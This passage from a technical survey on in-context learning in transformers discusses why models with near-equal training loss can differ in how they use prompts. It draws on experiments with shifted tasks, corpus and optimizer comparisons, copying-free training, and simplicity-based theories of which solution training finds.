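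The loss slightly favours the specialized rule, but training produces the general one. The size of the loss advantage also doesn't seem to determine where the switch occurs. Goddard and colleagues found the switch near 120° in both three and ten dimensions, although a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten. Knowing the cap therefore lowers the loss by 0.29 nats per prompt in three dimensions but only 0.06 in ten.

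It was also near 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers. A second set of runs, with new initial weights and newly drawn tasks, gave consistent results. The models seem to share one reproducible behaviour that loss does not explain, rather than behaving differently from each other at equal loss.

The number of training tasks still matters. Among 480 models trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, those trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded only inside it. Succeeding everywhere required both many tasks and a wide cap. The switch also appeared in a classification task and in regression with a small nonlinear network as the target, at angles from about 60° to 135°.

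### Targets larger than any in training

Goddard and colleagues' shift changes a vector's direction but not its length. Their models also handled shorter vectors than those in training, as long as the cap was at least about 45° wide. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested larger targets instead. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then drew the test coefficients from a wider range.

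Two examples determine a straight line, so least squares is exact at any scale. The table compares the transformer's squared error on straight lines with the errors from always answering zero and from kernel ridge regression, a standard method given the same examples.

| Largest test coefficient | Transformer | Transformer's error as a share of always answering zero | Kernel ridge regression (polynomial) |
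|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.002% | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 16% | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 39% | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 61% | 0.002 |

The transformer, least squares and kernel regression are all close to perfect on the training distribution, so training loss would not distinguish them, yet only the transformer fails on prompts outside that distribution. The transformers had very similar error curves for all six degrees. Longer training, a wider range of training data, other encodings and a gradual curriculum changed the size of the errors but not the pattern. Rescaling each prompt by the size of its own labels had the same effect, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the network fails only because the numbers are unfamiliar. The curves are based on five test draws, not five training runs, so they do not show how much the results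 depend on the random seed used in training.

Naim and colleagues trace part of the failure to the architecture. Most transformers normalize the final internal representation before turning it into an output, which keeps the representation within a fixed range and so puts a fixed bound on the output, whatever the prompt contains. The researchers prove this and observe predictions levelling off at fixed values. A network they trained without the final normalization did very well in distribution and no longer had this limit, but its error still rose sharply with larger coefficients. They attribute the rest of the failure to attention, which concentrates on a few of the examples when the prompt moves away from the training range.

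The training loss cannot penalize a bounded output because the bound adds no error on targets inside the training range. Switching to another architecture might remove the failure without changing the training loss.

### Prompts longer than any in training

Training also does not determine what a model does with prompts longer than those it was trained on, even if their content is familiar. In *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025) found that their transformers kept improving on such prompts. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens through a modified form of Bayesian inference.

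In their task, a prompt is a set of counts, such as the number of accidents each of n drivers had last year. Each driver has an underlying accident rate, the rates come from an unknown distribution G, and the model must estimate every rate. A Bayes predictor uses all the counts to infer G and then uses G to improve each estimate. A tempered posterior, or α-posterior, differs from the ordinary one only in raising the likelihood to a power α:

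weight of G ∝ prior(G) · (likelihood of the data under G)^α.

With α = 1/4, four observations carry as much evidence as one normally would. Cannella and colleagues predict that a transformer trained on prompts of length n and tested on length m will behave as if α = n/m. Their transformers have no positional encoding and no causal mask, so the output for each count depends only on that count and on the proportions of different counts in the prompt, and repeating the same data four times doesn't change it. The network therefore treats a prompt of any length as if it were n observations with the same proportions.

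To test this, the researchers trained transformers on mixtures of two, five or ten candidate distributions, for which they could compute the exact posterior. On prompts of the training length, the outputs were very close to those of ordinary Bayesian inference. On longer prompts, they compared the outputs with α-posteriors for a range of α, and the closest match was at an α of about n/m for each pair of lengths they tried.

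Ordinary and tempered inference are identical at the training length, so no amount of training data of that length could favour one over the other. The architecture determines which one the model uses. Here again, the evidence suggests a single predictable behaviour that the loss does not determine.

The same formula can be applied to the coins. Suppose a model trains on sequences of 50 tosses and then receives 5,000 tosses of a fair coin, with 70 more heads than tails. Exact Bayes predicts heads with probability very close to 2/3. Tempering divides the lead by 100, so the odds on the 2/3 coin are only 2^0.7 to 1, and the predicted probability of heads is 0.54. This reduces the extra loss from 0.059 nats to 0.003, and the extra loss goes to zero as the prompt gets longer. An idealized network of this kind would therefore do better than Bayes on a fair coin because it cannot detect the prompt's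 length. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and the theorem does not apply to most language models because they have a causal mask.

### Choosing the training tasks

Cannella and colleagues' main theorem gives a way to avoid misspecification altogether. If the training prior puts enough weight near every distribution G on a bounded range, the resulting Bayes predictor does almost as well as possible on all of them, with an excess error of roughly 1/n. Feder and Urbanke's second coin model is a simple case, since its training tasks included every bias.

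When training can't cover every task, the shape of the task distribution affects how a model handles unusual ones. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares distributions with light and heavy tails. Suppose each task is a single number and a prompt comes from the task at 10. Under a standard normal prior, the examples must supply 50 nats of evidence to make up for that task being less probable than one at 0. Under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, they need only about 7. A model trained with the second prior should recognize the unusual task from far fewer examples.

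However, extreme tasks also make training data less representative. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between a model's training loss and its expected loss on new tasks, and their favourable bound holds under narrower conditions when the task distribution has fewer finite moments. They conclude that heavy tails help a model identify the right task after a shift but harm generalization when training data are limited, and they report experiments on random processes that support this. Because their comparison varies the training distribution, the models' losses are not comparable. The results are therefore evidence about which training data to use, but they do not show whether models with equal loss behave differently.

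Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer with linear attention when test tasks vary in different directions from training tasks. Adding training tasks steadily reduces the error if the two sets align well, but can increase it if they align badly. The formula can be exact because the researchers specify the architecture and pick the solution with the smallest weights, which together determine the model's response to every prompt, including those outside the training distribution.

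Theories of language prompts have to add a similar assumption. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) consider familiar tasks paired with instructions that never accompanied them in training. For instance, a speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", when the word appeared in a model's training data mostly in code, where it means "undo". The pretraining distribution doesn't determine the response to such a prompt, so the researchers assume that the model's behavior extends smoothly from familiar instructions to the new one.

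Under that assumption, one misleading instruction adds a fixed amount of evidence for the wrong task, while each worked example adds evidence for the right one. Enough examples therefore outweigh the instruction, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, apart from a term for how far the real model departs from the assumed extension. The result is the same if the same instruction is repeated before every example. But if each example comes with its own unfamiliar instruction, the misleading evidence also grows, and more examples may not help.

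## Language models with matched loss: what comparisons show

When the data are coin tosses or straight lines, researchers can calculate the lowest possible loss and measure how far a model is from it. Nobody knows that minimum for real text, so the best available evidence comes from comparing trained models with one another. A fair comparison uses the same validation text and vocabulary for both models, and their losses should differ by less than the losses of ordinary reruns do. Reruns of GPT-2 small differed by up to about 0.03 nats.

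The type of test matters too. Only few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, gives direct evidence about in-context learning. Zero-shot prompting gives the model the question without examples, so the difference between a model's two scores roughly measures how much it learns from the examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it shows how well a model adapts to further training, which is a separate ability.

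### Models trained on different text

*On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the earliest large comparisons that used few-shot prompts. Researchers at the Korean company NAVER trained versions of its HyperCLOVA model on different collections of Korean text. The main models all had 1.3 billion parameters and the same vocabulary, and nearly all of them trained on about 150 billion tokens, with smaller collections repeated as needed. The researchers measured perplexity on a shared validation set of 10,000 examples from each of seven collections.

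Two of their tests were labeling film reviews as positive or negative and sorting news headlines into seven topics. The few-shot prompts for both contained 70 examples. The table shows accuracy for the reviews, where guessing gives about 50%, and an F1 score out of 100 for the headlines.

| Training text | Perplexity | Reviews, no examples | Reviews, 70 examples | Headlines, no examples | Headlines, 70 examples |
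|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152.4 | 75.3 | 83.5 | 49.3 | 60.7 |
| Online forums | 170.9 | 69.4 | 57.8 | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| Questions and answers | 187.8 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 36.1 | 9.2 |
| Comment threads | 225.4 | 57.7 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 36.2 |
| Five public datasets | 226.0 | 72.5 | 69.9 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| News | 234.8 | 55.0 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 14.4 |

The model trained on comment threads and the model trained on the public datasets differ by only 0.003 nats in loss. Yet putting 70 examples in the prompt raised the comments model's accuracy on film reviews by 22 points and lowered the other model's by almost three points. The forum model had a loss 0.28 nats lower than the comments model, but the examples made it worse at both tasks. The model trained on news had a good zero-shot score on news headlines, but that score fell by more than two thirds when the prompt contained examples.

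Two other models with nearly equal perplexity also had similar amounts of training text. One, trained on 27 billion tokens of blogs, had a perplexity of 165.6, and the other, trained on 28.7 billion tokens of questions and answers plus encyclopedia articles, had 164.7. With examples in the prompt, the blog model scored 80% on film reviews and the other model 59%. On a reading test, whose prompts contained a passage and four answered questions about it, the blog model gave exactly the right answer 11% of the time and the other model 42%. Models trained on only questions and answers or only encyclopedia articles scored below 5% on the reading test. Shin and colleagues caution against comparing the perplexity of models trained on one kind of text with that of models trained on several, because variety in the training text generally lowers perplexity on a mixed validation set. Their caution matters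 for judging which model is better, but these two models do have nearly equal loss on the same text.

These results show that models with equal average loss can differ greatly in in-context learning, but they are weaker evidence for non-identifiability in the strict sense. The formal argument concerns models that are all close to the same distribution, whereas each of these models learned from a different one. Their average losses match, but their losses on particular kinds of text differ widely. On news, the comments model had a perplexity of 176 and the public-datasets model 84, a difference of 0.74 nats. On comment threads, they had perplexities of 390 and 1,086, a difference of 1.02 nats. Anyone who measured loss separately on each kind of text could easily tell the models apart.

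Shin and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. These models' performance differed much less after fine-tuning than with few-shot prompts, so a comparison based only on fine-tuning would have missed most of the variation in in-context learning. The review scores are averages over 12 selections of examples, but there was only one model per collection, so we can't tell how much another random seed would have changed the scores.

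### Different training methods on the same text

A stricter comparison keeps the training text fixed and changes only how the model learns from it. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 with artificial text. Besides the adversarial training described earlier, they found two ways to change a model's accuracy on later tasks with little change in its loss. One was to continue training after the loss had stopped falling, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another. The other was to use a larger model. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones scored up to 6.9 points higher with a linear probe. They tested the models only with linear probes and fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether such models respond differently to examples in a prompt.

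In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary language models. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, and many developers use a strength of 0.1. The researchers varied this strength while keeping the architecture, data and other settings the same. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as mathematical and medical reasoning and tested them without examples in the prompt.

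A one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter had a loss of 2.6088 nats at the usual strength, 2.6208 at a strength of 0.3, and 2.7064 at a strength of 1.0. After fine-tuning, the model with the lowest loss did the worst of the three, and the 0.3 model did noticeably better despite starting with a loss 0.012 nats higher. Lower loss still tended to go with better results overall, though the researchers treat their correlations as only suggestive because they had at most ten models in each group. The models were fine-tuned before they were tested, so these results don't show whether the lowest-loss model was also the worst at few-shot prompting.

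The *Nexus* optimizer (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison we want. Standard training averages the gradients of several batches of text, all computed at the same weights, and then updates the weights once. Nexus instead takes a small step after each batch on a copy of the model, so that each gradient reflects the changes made for earlier batches. It then gives the copy's total movement to AdamW, a standard optimizer, as the gradient. This favours weights at which different kinds of text produce similar gradients.

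The researchers trained three-billion-parameter models with plain AdamW and with Nexus, using the same architecture, data and settings. In their main comparison, the loss was 1.606 nats with AdamW and 1.602 with Nexus. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 44% with AdamW and 59% with Nexus. The table also shows results for changes in the amount or mixture of training text, or in the learning-rate decay schedule. The last column averages eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In each cell, the AdamW figure comes first.

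| Training condition | Loss (AdamW / Nexus) | GSM8K, % | Average of eight benchmarks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, 10% mathematics | 1.606 / 1.602 | 44 / 59 | 37.1 / 40.3 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 1.591 / 1.588 | 54 / 62 | 38.0 / 41.7 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 1.526 / 1.528 | 60 / 59 | 41.0 / 43.4 |
| 40% mathematics | 1.336 / 1.339 | 64 / 70 | 40.6 / 44.4 |
| 70% mathematics | 1.033 / 1.040 | 77 / 76 | 41.7 / 44.1 |
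| Public dataset | 1.330 / 1.338 | 44 / 47 | 39.0 / 41.2 |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K is the largest across the six conditions. The average gain is five points, and two conditions had a one-point loss. The GSM8K scores are all whole percentages, which would be consistent with a test of 100 problems. If so, the choice of problems alone could easily move a score by five points. That choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain in the main comparison, because the Nexus model solved over 95% of the problems that the AdamW model solved, plus many others. But the result clearly depends on how the model was trained.

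The gain in the average is more dependable. It is between 2.2 and 3.8 points in every condition, while the losses never differ by more than 0.008 nats. Chen and colleagues also repeated the main comparison with a second pair of models. The averages were 37.4% for AdamW and 40.3% for Nexus, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.3 points. There were only two runs of each, but the difference is much larger than the spread. An earlier checkpoint gives some reason for caution. AdamW had the higher average there, 41.4% to 39.9%, even though Nexus had the lower loss on most of the same benchmarks.

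It is less clear that Nexus changes in-context learning. The section that introduces the benchmarks doesn't give the number of examples per prompt, and a model can do better on GSM8K because it is better at arithmetic. Telling better in-context learning from better arithmetic would require comparing each model's scores with and without examples, as the Korean results allow.

The improvement may also show up in the loss. On GSM8K text, the Nexus model's loss was 0.032 nats lower. Mathematics made up a tenth of the training mixture, so if loss on all mathematical text fell by that much, the overall loss would fall by about 0.003 nats, close to the whole difference of 0.004. The models may therefore differ on a fairly common type of text, and measuring the loss on mathematics separately could reveal this. Reversed film reviews are too rare for such a simple remedy.

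### Copying and other in-context tasks

Some in-context abilities have a large effect on the loss, most clearly the copying done by induction heads. Olsson and colleagues linked the sudden appearance of these heads in training to in-context learning in general. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested that link by removing the reward for copying.

Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if the same pair of tokens, the previous one and this one, has already occurred in the context. When "the Dursleys" appears for the second time, for example, the name stays in the input, but predicting it doesn't count toward the loss. This rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. It also discouraged copying, because wherever the loss still counted, the correct token had never followed the previous token earlier in the context.

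The researchers trained a standard model and a HAPAX model, each with one billion parameters, on the same text for 19,900 steps. To test copying, they gave the models a random sequence of 25 tokens, repeated it without its last token, and asked for that token. After 5,000 steps, the standard model was right 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the number of ignored tokens does not explain the HAPAX model's low score.

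The losses were far from equal. After 5,000 steps, the standard model had a loss of 2.67 nats on ordinary validation text, the randomly masked model 2.70 and the HAPAX model 3.76. Copying could predict 31.7% of tokens. If the standard and HAPAX models are about equally good on the rest, the difference of 1.09 nats amounts to about 3.4 nats for each token that copying could predict. By the earlier ε/m bound, a model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats can have an average divergence of only about 0.03 nats on these tokens, so a model that cannot copy repeated text is unlikely to have a loss that low.

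Şahin and colleagues tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that call for an answer other than a copied continuation, such as naming a country's capital, translating a word or changing its grammatical form. Each prompt contained five examples. Here, however, the two models scored similarly at the end of training, with the standard model averaging 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%.

Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples, and a tendency to repeat words from the prompt helps. The researchers therefore reran the tests with examples that never had the same answer as the final question. The standard model's average fell to 15.1%, and the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1%.

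| Type of task | Standard model, % | HAPAX model, % | Standard model, answer not among examples, % | HAPAX model, answer not among examples, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

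On sentence-level tasks where the right answer could appear among the examples, the HAPAX model scored only 9.4%, against 39.2% for the standard model, a serious weakness that is not visible in the average. The prompt with reversed film reviews is of this kind, because the correct label, "negative", already appears in it twice. A model trained to avoid repetition might do badly on this prompt because it avoids repeating the label, even if it understands the reversal.

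In this experiment, one model's loss was more than a nat higher than the other's, a huge difference for this field, yet its average few-shot score was about the same or better. Because the losses were not equal, this shows the converse problem rather than non-identifiability itself. The main results come from one run of each method, but two further seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

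The in-context learning score, which compares the loss late and early in a text, was also a poor guide to the non-copying abilities. During training, it improved suddenly in the standard model and got worse in the HAPAX model, although both acquired these abilities at about the same time. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the score to tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden jump disappeared and the models no longer differed significantly. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that the score and accuracy on example prompts measure different things, and it adds evidence from an intervention during training.

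### Where loss predicts few-shot performance

Despite these exceptions, loss often predicts few-shot scores well. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues kept the training corpus, vocabulary and architecture fixed, and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. Shin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern within a single training run on their full corpus, where few-shot scores rose on all their tasks as perplexity fell. Perplexity and few-shot scores matched poorly only when they compared models trained on different corpora.

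Later work partly supports this. Chen and colleagues plotted average benchmark loss against pretraining loss for several optimizers. The curve for Muon, a newer optimizer that changes each weight matrix as a whole, almost coincided with the curve for AdamW. Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW (1.577 against 1.606), and its average accuracy was 2.3 points higher, so it seems to have moved further along the same curve. Nexus had a lower benchmark loss at the same pretraining loss. Halving the batch size also lowered the curve, but by less, and it raised the pretraining loss.

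Loss and accuracy can be strongly related across model sizes even if models with equal loss differ in accuracy. The five AdamW models in the Nexus study ranged from 130 million to 2.3 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Across these models, loss would look like an excellent predictor of accuracy: it fell from 2.038 to 1.606 nats as average accuracy rose from 15.4% to 37.1%, or about half a point for every 0.01 nats. At that rate, the 3.2-point gain from Nexus would correspond to a fall in loss of about 0.06 nats, or 0.04 nats if we use only the two largest models, but loss actually fell by 0.004 nats.

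How well loss predicts ability depends on what the developers vary. A lower loss usually comes with better few-shot scores if they make a model bigger or train it for longer on the same data, but comparing models by loss can mislead if they change the data or deliberately change which solution the optimizer prefers. The evidence for the link between loss and few-shot scores comes mostly from standard benchmarks, so we can infer little from it about prompts as unusual as reversed reviews.

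### Agreement across batches of text

The most systematic evidence against large hidden differences concerns the loss itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, asked whether models trained in different ways find the same text hard. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 nats on one passage and 3.5 on another. If a better model has 2.9 and 3.4, the difference between the passages is unchanged. In general, the property requires

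L(first model, d) − L(first model, d′) = L(second model, d) − L(second model, d′)

for any two validation tokens d and d′, each taken with the text before it. This is the same as saying that the second model's loss differs from the first's by a constant amount everywhere. Zhang and colleagues call it relative generalization invariance.

Researchers trained models with 124 million, 700 million and 4.5 billion parameters on web text, using six optimizers, including Adam (the basis of AdamW) and Muon. Models of the same size started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order. Among the smallest models, the one trained with Muon had a loss about 0.07 nats lower than the one trained with Adam on nearly all of 20,480 batches of validation text.

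To measure agreement, they subtracted each model's average loss and calculated a concordance coefficient, which equals 1 if the remaining batch-to-batch differences are identical. After 2,000 steps, the coefficient between Adam and each of the other optimizers was above 0.95, even in the worst of ten random seeds. Models that started from different initial weights also came to agree, and the agreement held when the learning rate and momentum changed. Such agreement is a much stronger condition than an equal average loss, because it rules out large trade-offs between batches like those between the two Korean models.

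Changing the training text had a greater effect. When one model learned from the original web text and the other from scientific papers or computer code, the coefficient stayed below 0.95 throughout training. When the second model learned from a different collection of web text, the coefficient rose and then fell. This fits the Korean results, where models trained on different collections had very different losses on each kind of text.

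But agreement between batches cannot rule out differences on rare prompts. Suppose a batch has 30,000 tokens, from 15 documents of 2,000 tokens each, and one document in 10,000 is a list of reviews with 20 reversed labels. About one batch in 670 would contain such a list. A model that confidently gets all 20 labels wrong, at 2.46 nats each, adds about 0.0016 nats to the loss of that batch. This is roughly a fortieth of the gap between Adam and Muon and affects only around 31 of the 20,480 batches, so the concordance coefficient would hardly change.

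The threshold of 0.95 leaves room for larger differences too. Let s be the standard deviation of one model's batch losses, and suppose that the other model's losses are the same apart from a constant shift and an unrelated error with standard deviation r. The concordance is then

1 / ( 1 + r²/(2s²) ).

At a threshold of 0.95, r is about 0.32s. Two models can therefore meet the threshold while differing on individual batches by about a third of the ordinary variation between batches.

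A constant shift cannot hold exactly for every possible next token. If the Muon-trained model's loss were 0.07 nats lower on all of them, it would give each token about 7% more probability than the Adam-trained model does, and its probabilities would add up to 1.07. A better model has to make some tokens more likely and others less likely. So the agreement describes averages over text that occurs, and is compatible with the finding that separate training runs of the same model make noticeably different predictions.

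The Nexus results suggest that an optimizer can also break the pattern on text unlike the validation set. Compared with AdamW, Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 nats and the loss on six of the eight benchmarks by 0.019 to 0.037, which is roughly a constant shift. Nexus lowered the pretraining loss by only 0.004 but the loss on six benchmarks by 0.024 to 0.032. Nexus was not among the six optimizers that Zhang and colleagues tested.

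### Changes of architecture

Zhang and colleagues also varied the network's design. They replaced its position encoding, changed its activation functions, and limited attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. In each case, concordance with the original design rose above 0.95 during training. The same happened when they halved the width from 768 to 384, but a model with a width of 64 did not reach agreement with the original.

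The sliding window is the most relevant of these changes for in-context learning. With full attention, a model can attend directly to any earlier example, while a model with a window has to pass information from distant examples through several layers. This difference may matter for long prompts of worked examples. We can't determine whether it does from similar losses on web text, because a model can predict most words in such text without using distant context.

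The experiment tested only transformers, not recurrent or state-space models such as Mamba, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state. Copying an arbitrary passage should be harder for them once it exceeds what that state can store. In the small experiments described earlier, neither LSTMs nor transformers were consistently better, since LSTMs did better on prompts from hidden Markov models but worse on the impossible strings of a's and b's.

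Some evidence suggests that a transformer's shape also matters. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Tay and colleagues in which a deep, narrow transformer did better on later tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss. This result also concerns transfer to later tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about learning from a prompt.

Agreement between designs weakened as the test text became less like the training text. Zhang and colleagues trained models with full attention and with the sliding window on the same web text, then compared them on text from other sources. The concordance stayed high on another web collection. It was lower on scientific papers and code but generally rose during training. No clear agreement emerged on sequences of random tokens.

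## Why training settles on one solution among near-equals

Reizinger and colleagues proved that a model near the minimum loss can fail to learn from its prompt, but none of the networks that Xie and colleagues trained on a full mixture of concepts failed in this way. Reizinger and colleagues attribute such successes to inductive bias, which they liken to "a prior distribution over models" because training reaches some minimum-loss models far more often than others. A property that the loss does not determine might therefore become identifiable if we consider only the solutions an optimizer can reach.

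This comparison doesn't explain much until we know which models the prior favours and how much data it takes to override the prior. Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether architecture and data favour in-context learning. Several groups have since proposed answers for the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Because the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, they have to explain why training would ever find the generalizing one.

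### A shorter rule with a higher loss

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* borrows a method from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best possible response under given limits. It treats a trained transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors:

output = a · memorizing + (1 − a) · generalizing, with a = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)),

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

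N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the extra loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks, and ΔK is the extra complexity of the memorizing predictor. When η is negative, the generalizing predictor has more weight.

The researchers define a predictor's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that implements it. Nobody can compute that length in general, so they compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the smallest file size instead. The memorizing predictor's file must contain every training task, so it grows with the pool. They then raised each file size to a power β to account for the difficulty of implementing long programs in a transformer. ΔK is the difference between the two results, multiplied by ln 2.

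An ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same amount of evidence from every training sequence. The exponent 1 − α makes later steps count for less, reflecting the way loss falls ever more slowly during training. Early on, ΔK dominates and the model generalizes. If there are few enough tasks, the loss term eventually overtakes it, and the model starts to memorize at about step

N* = ( ΔK / (γ · ΔL) )^(1/(1−α)).

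Suppose α is 0.5, and a larger pool of tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL. The ratio ΔK/ΔL then quadruples, so N* becomes 16 times as large. This would explain why a moderate increase in task diversity can make in-context learning last much longer.

The researchers tested the formula on regression, on balls drawn from urns and on a classification task. They fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs, and checked the formula on combinations of training time and pool size left out of the fit. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, varying network width, prompt length and task dimension. The formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on regression and matched 92% of their classifications. On the urn task, the rank correlation was 0.97. The formula also correctly predicted that the time to memorization on the urn task would grow faster than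 the number of tasks, although the two longest times departed from the predicted curve.

This is an impressive fit for three parameters, but it covers only sequences from the training tasks. The researchers also chose the two candidate predictors in advance, and they say a crucial limitation is their assumption about how program length relates to difficulty for a transformer. Wider networks memorized more, which the formula captures with a smaller β. Since β is fitted, the formula describes the effect of width but doesn't explain it.

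The formula also closely links the mixture's loss to its behaviour. For squared error, the mixture's excess loss is (1 − a)² times the gap between the two predictors on training tasks, and a² times the gap on new tasks.

| Weight on the memorizing predictor (a) | Excess loss on training tasks, share of the gap | Excess loss on new tasks, share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 81% |
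| 0.7 | 9% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Two mixtures with the same pool and exactly the same training loss must have the same a, and so behave the same on every prompt. The framework therefore excludes strict non-identifiability by assumption. Near the minimum, however, mixtures with slightly different training losses can behave very differently. Going from a = 1 to a = 0.9 raises the loss on training tasks by 1% of the gap and removes 19% of the excess loss on new tasks.

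### Simple polynomials first

Turnbull and Simon derive the same rise and fall of generalization without fitting anything to training curves. They study kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input by combining the training outputs according to how similar their inputs are to the new one. The similarity measure is fixed, so the method cannot learn new internal features or build circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together.

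A kernel method learns the components of its target function in a predictable order. For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon consider, it first learns the components that are low-degree polynomials of the prompt. To see why this matters, consider the pool with slopes +1 and −1 and a prompt of ten examples, again with x = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. Let u be the average output. The table compares the best rule that uses only u, the best rule that uses both u and u³, and the full memorizing rule.

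| Estimate of the slope | Squared error on the training slopes | Estimate when u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98u | 0.024 | 0.49 |
| 1.48u − 0.45u³ | 0.0025 | 0.68 |
| Memorizing rule | under 0.000001 | 1.00 |

The rule in the first row is ridge regression. Its coefficient depends only on the mean (0) and variance (1) of the training slopes, which match those of the normal distribution that ridge assumes. The cubic term depends on finer details of the pool, and would be zero if the slopes were normally distributed. Adding it lowers the training loss nearly tenfold, but pulls the estimate for the new slope towards a training slope.

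Turnbull and Simon show a similar result for vectors. The degree-one component predicts from the average training task. The main degree-three component multiplies each example's input by its output, adds up the results and applies the sum to the new input. This approximates ridge regression. Higher odd degrees add terms that depend on the skewness of the task pool, then its kurtosis, and so on. A kernel therefore generalizes when it has learned the memorizing rule only up to degree three, so Turnbull and Simon describe generalization as underfitting.

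A kernel needs about L²d²/2 training prompts to learn the degree-three part from L examples of d numbers each, which is only about 600 prompts for seven examples of five numbers. Learning the rest takes far longer. In a related network whose features also stay fixed, error on new tasks began to rise only after about ten million prompts.

The theory implies that the number of tasks matters less than their statistics. Turnbull and Simon tested this with just four tasks, each a vector of three numbers, chosen so that the four vectors had a mean of zero and equal spread in all directions. A fixed-feature network trained on these tasks handled new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after a billion prompts.

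The same reasoning predicted the outcome of their experiment with transformers, which do learn features. The researchers used pools of equal size but different kurtosis, and made the altered pools symmetric to remove skewness. The first term available for memorizing should then have degree seven, with a size set by the kurtosis. A pool closer to a normal distribution should therefore delay memorization, and it did. The optimal memorizing rules for the pools differed slightly, but too little to explain the delay.

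This is good causal evidence that transformers use these statistics to memorize, because the researchers predicted the effect of changing one feature of the data. It doesn't show that transformers learn like kernels in other respects. With 16 examples of eight numbers each, a degree-three rule's average estimate is only 16/25, or 64%, of the true task vector. The next useful term adds about 21 percentage points. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks that learn features often pick up this term earlier than a kernel would.

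### Simplicity in the space of weights

Carroll and colleagues measure a solution's simplicity by how precisely a network must set its weights to implement it. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, the statistics of models in which many settings of the weights can give the same function. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define it by volume. Start at a minimum of the loss and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε goes to zero, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

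ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor, and λ is the local learning coefficient.

For example, if a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. λ is therefore half the effective number of parameters, and a simple solution, meaning one with a small λ, has more weights around it with nearly the same loss.

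For a Bayesian learner, this room affects which solution is most probable. Call the simpler solution A and the more complex one B. After n training samples, the log odds of A over B are approximately

(λ_B − λ_A) · ln n − (loss of A − loss of B) · n.

Suppose B's coefficient is 50 higher than A's and its loss is 0.01 nats lower. After 10,000 samples, the log odds of A over B are 461 − 100 = 361, so the learner strongly favours A. After 100,000 samples, they are 576 − 1,000 = −424, so it strongly favours B. The preference switches at about 54,500 samples. If the loss difference were only 0.001 nats, it would switch at about 671,000.

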